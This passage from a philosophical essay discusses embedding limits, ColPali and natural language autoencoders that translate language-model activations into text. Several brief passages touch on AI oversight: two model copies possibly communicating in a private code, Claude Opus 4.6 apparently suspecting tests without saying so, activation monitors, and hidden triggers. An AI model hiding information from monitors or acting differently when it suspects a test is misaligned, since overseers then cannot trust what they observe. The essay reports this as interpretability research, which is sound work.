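Orion Weller and colleagues proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that the length of the vectors limits which combinations of documents any query can return. To estimate the limit in practice, they adjusted the vectors directly, without text or an encoder, and tried to make every pair of documents the top two results for some query. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that this would become impossible for vectors of 1,024 numbers at about 4 million documents.

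The researchers also built a test from very simple texts, each listing things that one person likes, with queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query had exactly two correct documents. With 50,000 documents, leading embedding models found less than 20 per cent of the correct ones in their top 100 results. They still struggled with only 46 documents, which make 1,035 possible pairs. A simple keyword search did very well on the test.

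Vector length can't fully explain the results on the smaller test. On the trend that Weller and colleagues fitted, a vector of about a dozen numbers should be enough for 46 documents, and the models' vectors had hundreds or thousands. The vectors had room for the required arrangement, but the encoders did not produce it. A model might therefore give a document an embedding from which an inverter could recover the words "likes quokkas", but be unable to use that fact to find the document.

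For images, *ColPali* (2024), by Manuel Faysse and colleagues, compares one vector with many. The researchers trained versions of the same vision-language model to find the page of a document that answers a query. One version averaged everything into a single vector per page. The other kept a vector for each of about a thousand patches and scored a page by matching each query token with the patch most similar to it:

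score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*qᵢ · pⱼ*)

Here *qᵢ* is the vector for the query's *i*th token and *pⱼ* is the vector for the page's *j*th patch. For a query about rainfall in Kenya, "Kenya" can match a label on a map while "rainfall" matches the title of a chart. A query scores 100 points if its only right page ranks first, 63 if it ranks second and 0 if it ranks below fifth. The single-vector version averaged 58.8 and the patch version 81.3.

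This is good evidence that a single vector makes less of a crowded page available for search. The reason is unclear, because the patch version both keeps the page's parts apart, as icons do on Quilty-Dunn's account, and stores many more numbers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both versions the same number of bits per page. If the patch version still did better, its advantage would come from keeping the parts apart.

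### Translating activations into text

Some recent methods test directly how much of an activation fits into a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed one, which starts with two copies of the language model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short passages about it, in under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation.

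The method's score is the fraction of variance explained. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average of all activations, then

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between rebuilt activations and the originals. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1.

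At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of texts, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learned to use them better. This raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

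The two copies could in principle score well by using a private code, in which the descriptions don't mean what they seem to mean. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the meaning of the text rather than its wording.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet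 with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

But the descriptions are often wrong in detail. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. This seriously limits the descriptions' use as evidence about richness, because a short description would leave out those details.

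A description may also contain more than the activation does. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama, a baseline that read the original text without activations was right 64 per cent of the time on average. The better method also scored 64 per cent, and the other scored 38 per cent. When the describing model had learned facts that the target model had not, it often included them in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could also infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

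Even an accurate score doesn't measure how much of the content a description captures. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for directions in a model's activations that tend, across many contexts, to make it say a particular word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these directions accounted for about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the vector for a typical concept. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped this small part of the vector for the corresponding part of another sport's vector, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest of the vector at the same strength had this effect 5 per cent of the time. A description could therefore explain most of the variance and still leave out nearly everything that affects the model's report.

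The same paper describes a language-model counterpart to the letter arrays. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the words that its activations were ready to produce. It did appear among them when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. The model evidently has the concept *adjective* by many standards, yet it seems to have used the grammatical information without exercising that concept. This supports the version of the state claim that concerns exercising concepts better than Sperling's results do, because the information affected the answer.

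In Sperling's experiment, the tone came after the letters, but here the model received its question before the passage, so the question could change how the model processed the passage. If the question came after the passage, the passage's activations would be the same in both conditions, and any difference would have to arise when the model used those activations.

Anthropic already uses translations of activations in safety work. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey thinks this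 makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor can be useful if it detects that a model suspects a test, even if it misses most other details, but a study of richness would need those details as well.

### If the description were perfect

If a future verbalizer scored 1 on every activation, the result would be philosophically interesting only if its descriptions stated what the activations represent. A verbalizer could also get a perfect score by listing an activation's numbers, which would describe the vehicle and leave out its content, or by quoting everything the model had read, since a copy of the model could then recompute the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find some quotation, but their 500-token limit prevents the verbalizer from copying out a long text in full.

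The hue unit already has such a description. Anyone who knows the code can calculate its activation exactly, as 10/360, from "a patch with a hue of 10 degrees". This shows that we can express the unit's content in our concepts, but the network itself lacks those concepts, since it has only six colour words.

The verbalizer complicates this slightly because it began as a copy of the model it describes. If it uses the word "adjective" correctly, the original model probably has the concept that word expresses. But the verbalizer has had extra training, and the original model never receives its own activations in this form. We would still have to test whether the original model can reason with the concept, and whether the activation being described depends on the model having that concept.

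A description that scores 1 also leaves open what kind of content an activation has. A list of the 600 marks in the occupancy grid is enough to rebuild the grid's state, but if Peacocke is right, the content of that state is a set of ways of filling space, and the list identifies that content without sharing its structure. The description of the hue unit would also score 1, but if beliefs have Russellian contents, someone who believes that description may believe exactly what the unit represents.

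An imperfect score is no better as evidence for nonconceptual content, because the description may be too short. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits can hold 65,536 bits, whereas 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can specify only about 8,300. Researchers could raise the limit to 5,000 tokens and see whether the score kept rising. If it levelled off, whatever the description still missed might be noise or information that the verbalizer cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the second possibility, giving the example of a hidden trigger that a model cannot state but other methods can detect.

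Teaching the verbalizer new words could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could apply the method to a vision-language model's activations for squiggles, then teach the verbalizer and reconstructor names for the squiggles while leaving the original model unchanged. This would avoid the problem in the earlier naming experiments, where learning the names altered the activations. If the score rose for new pictures of the same squiggles, the original activations must have carried the missing detail before it had a name.
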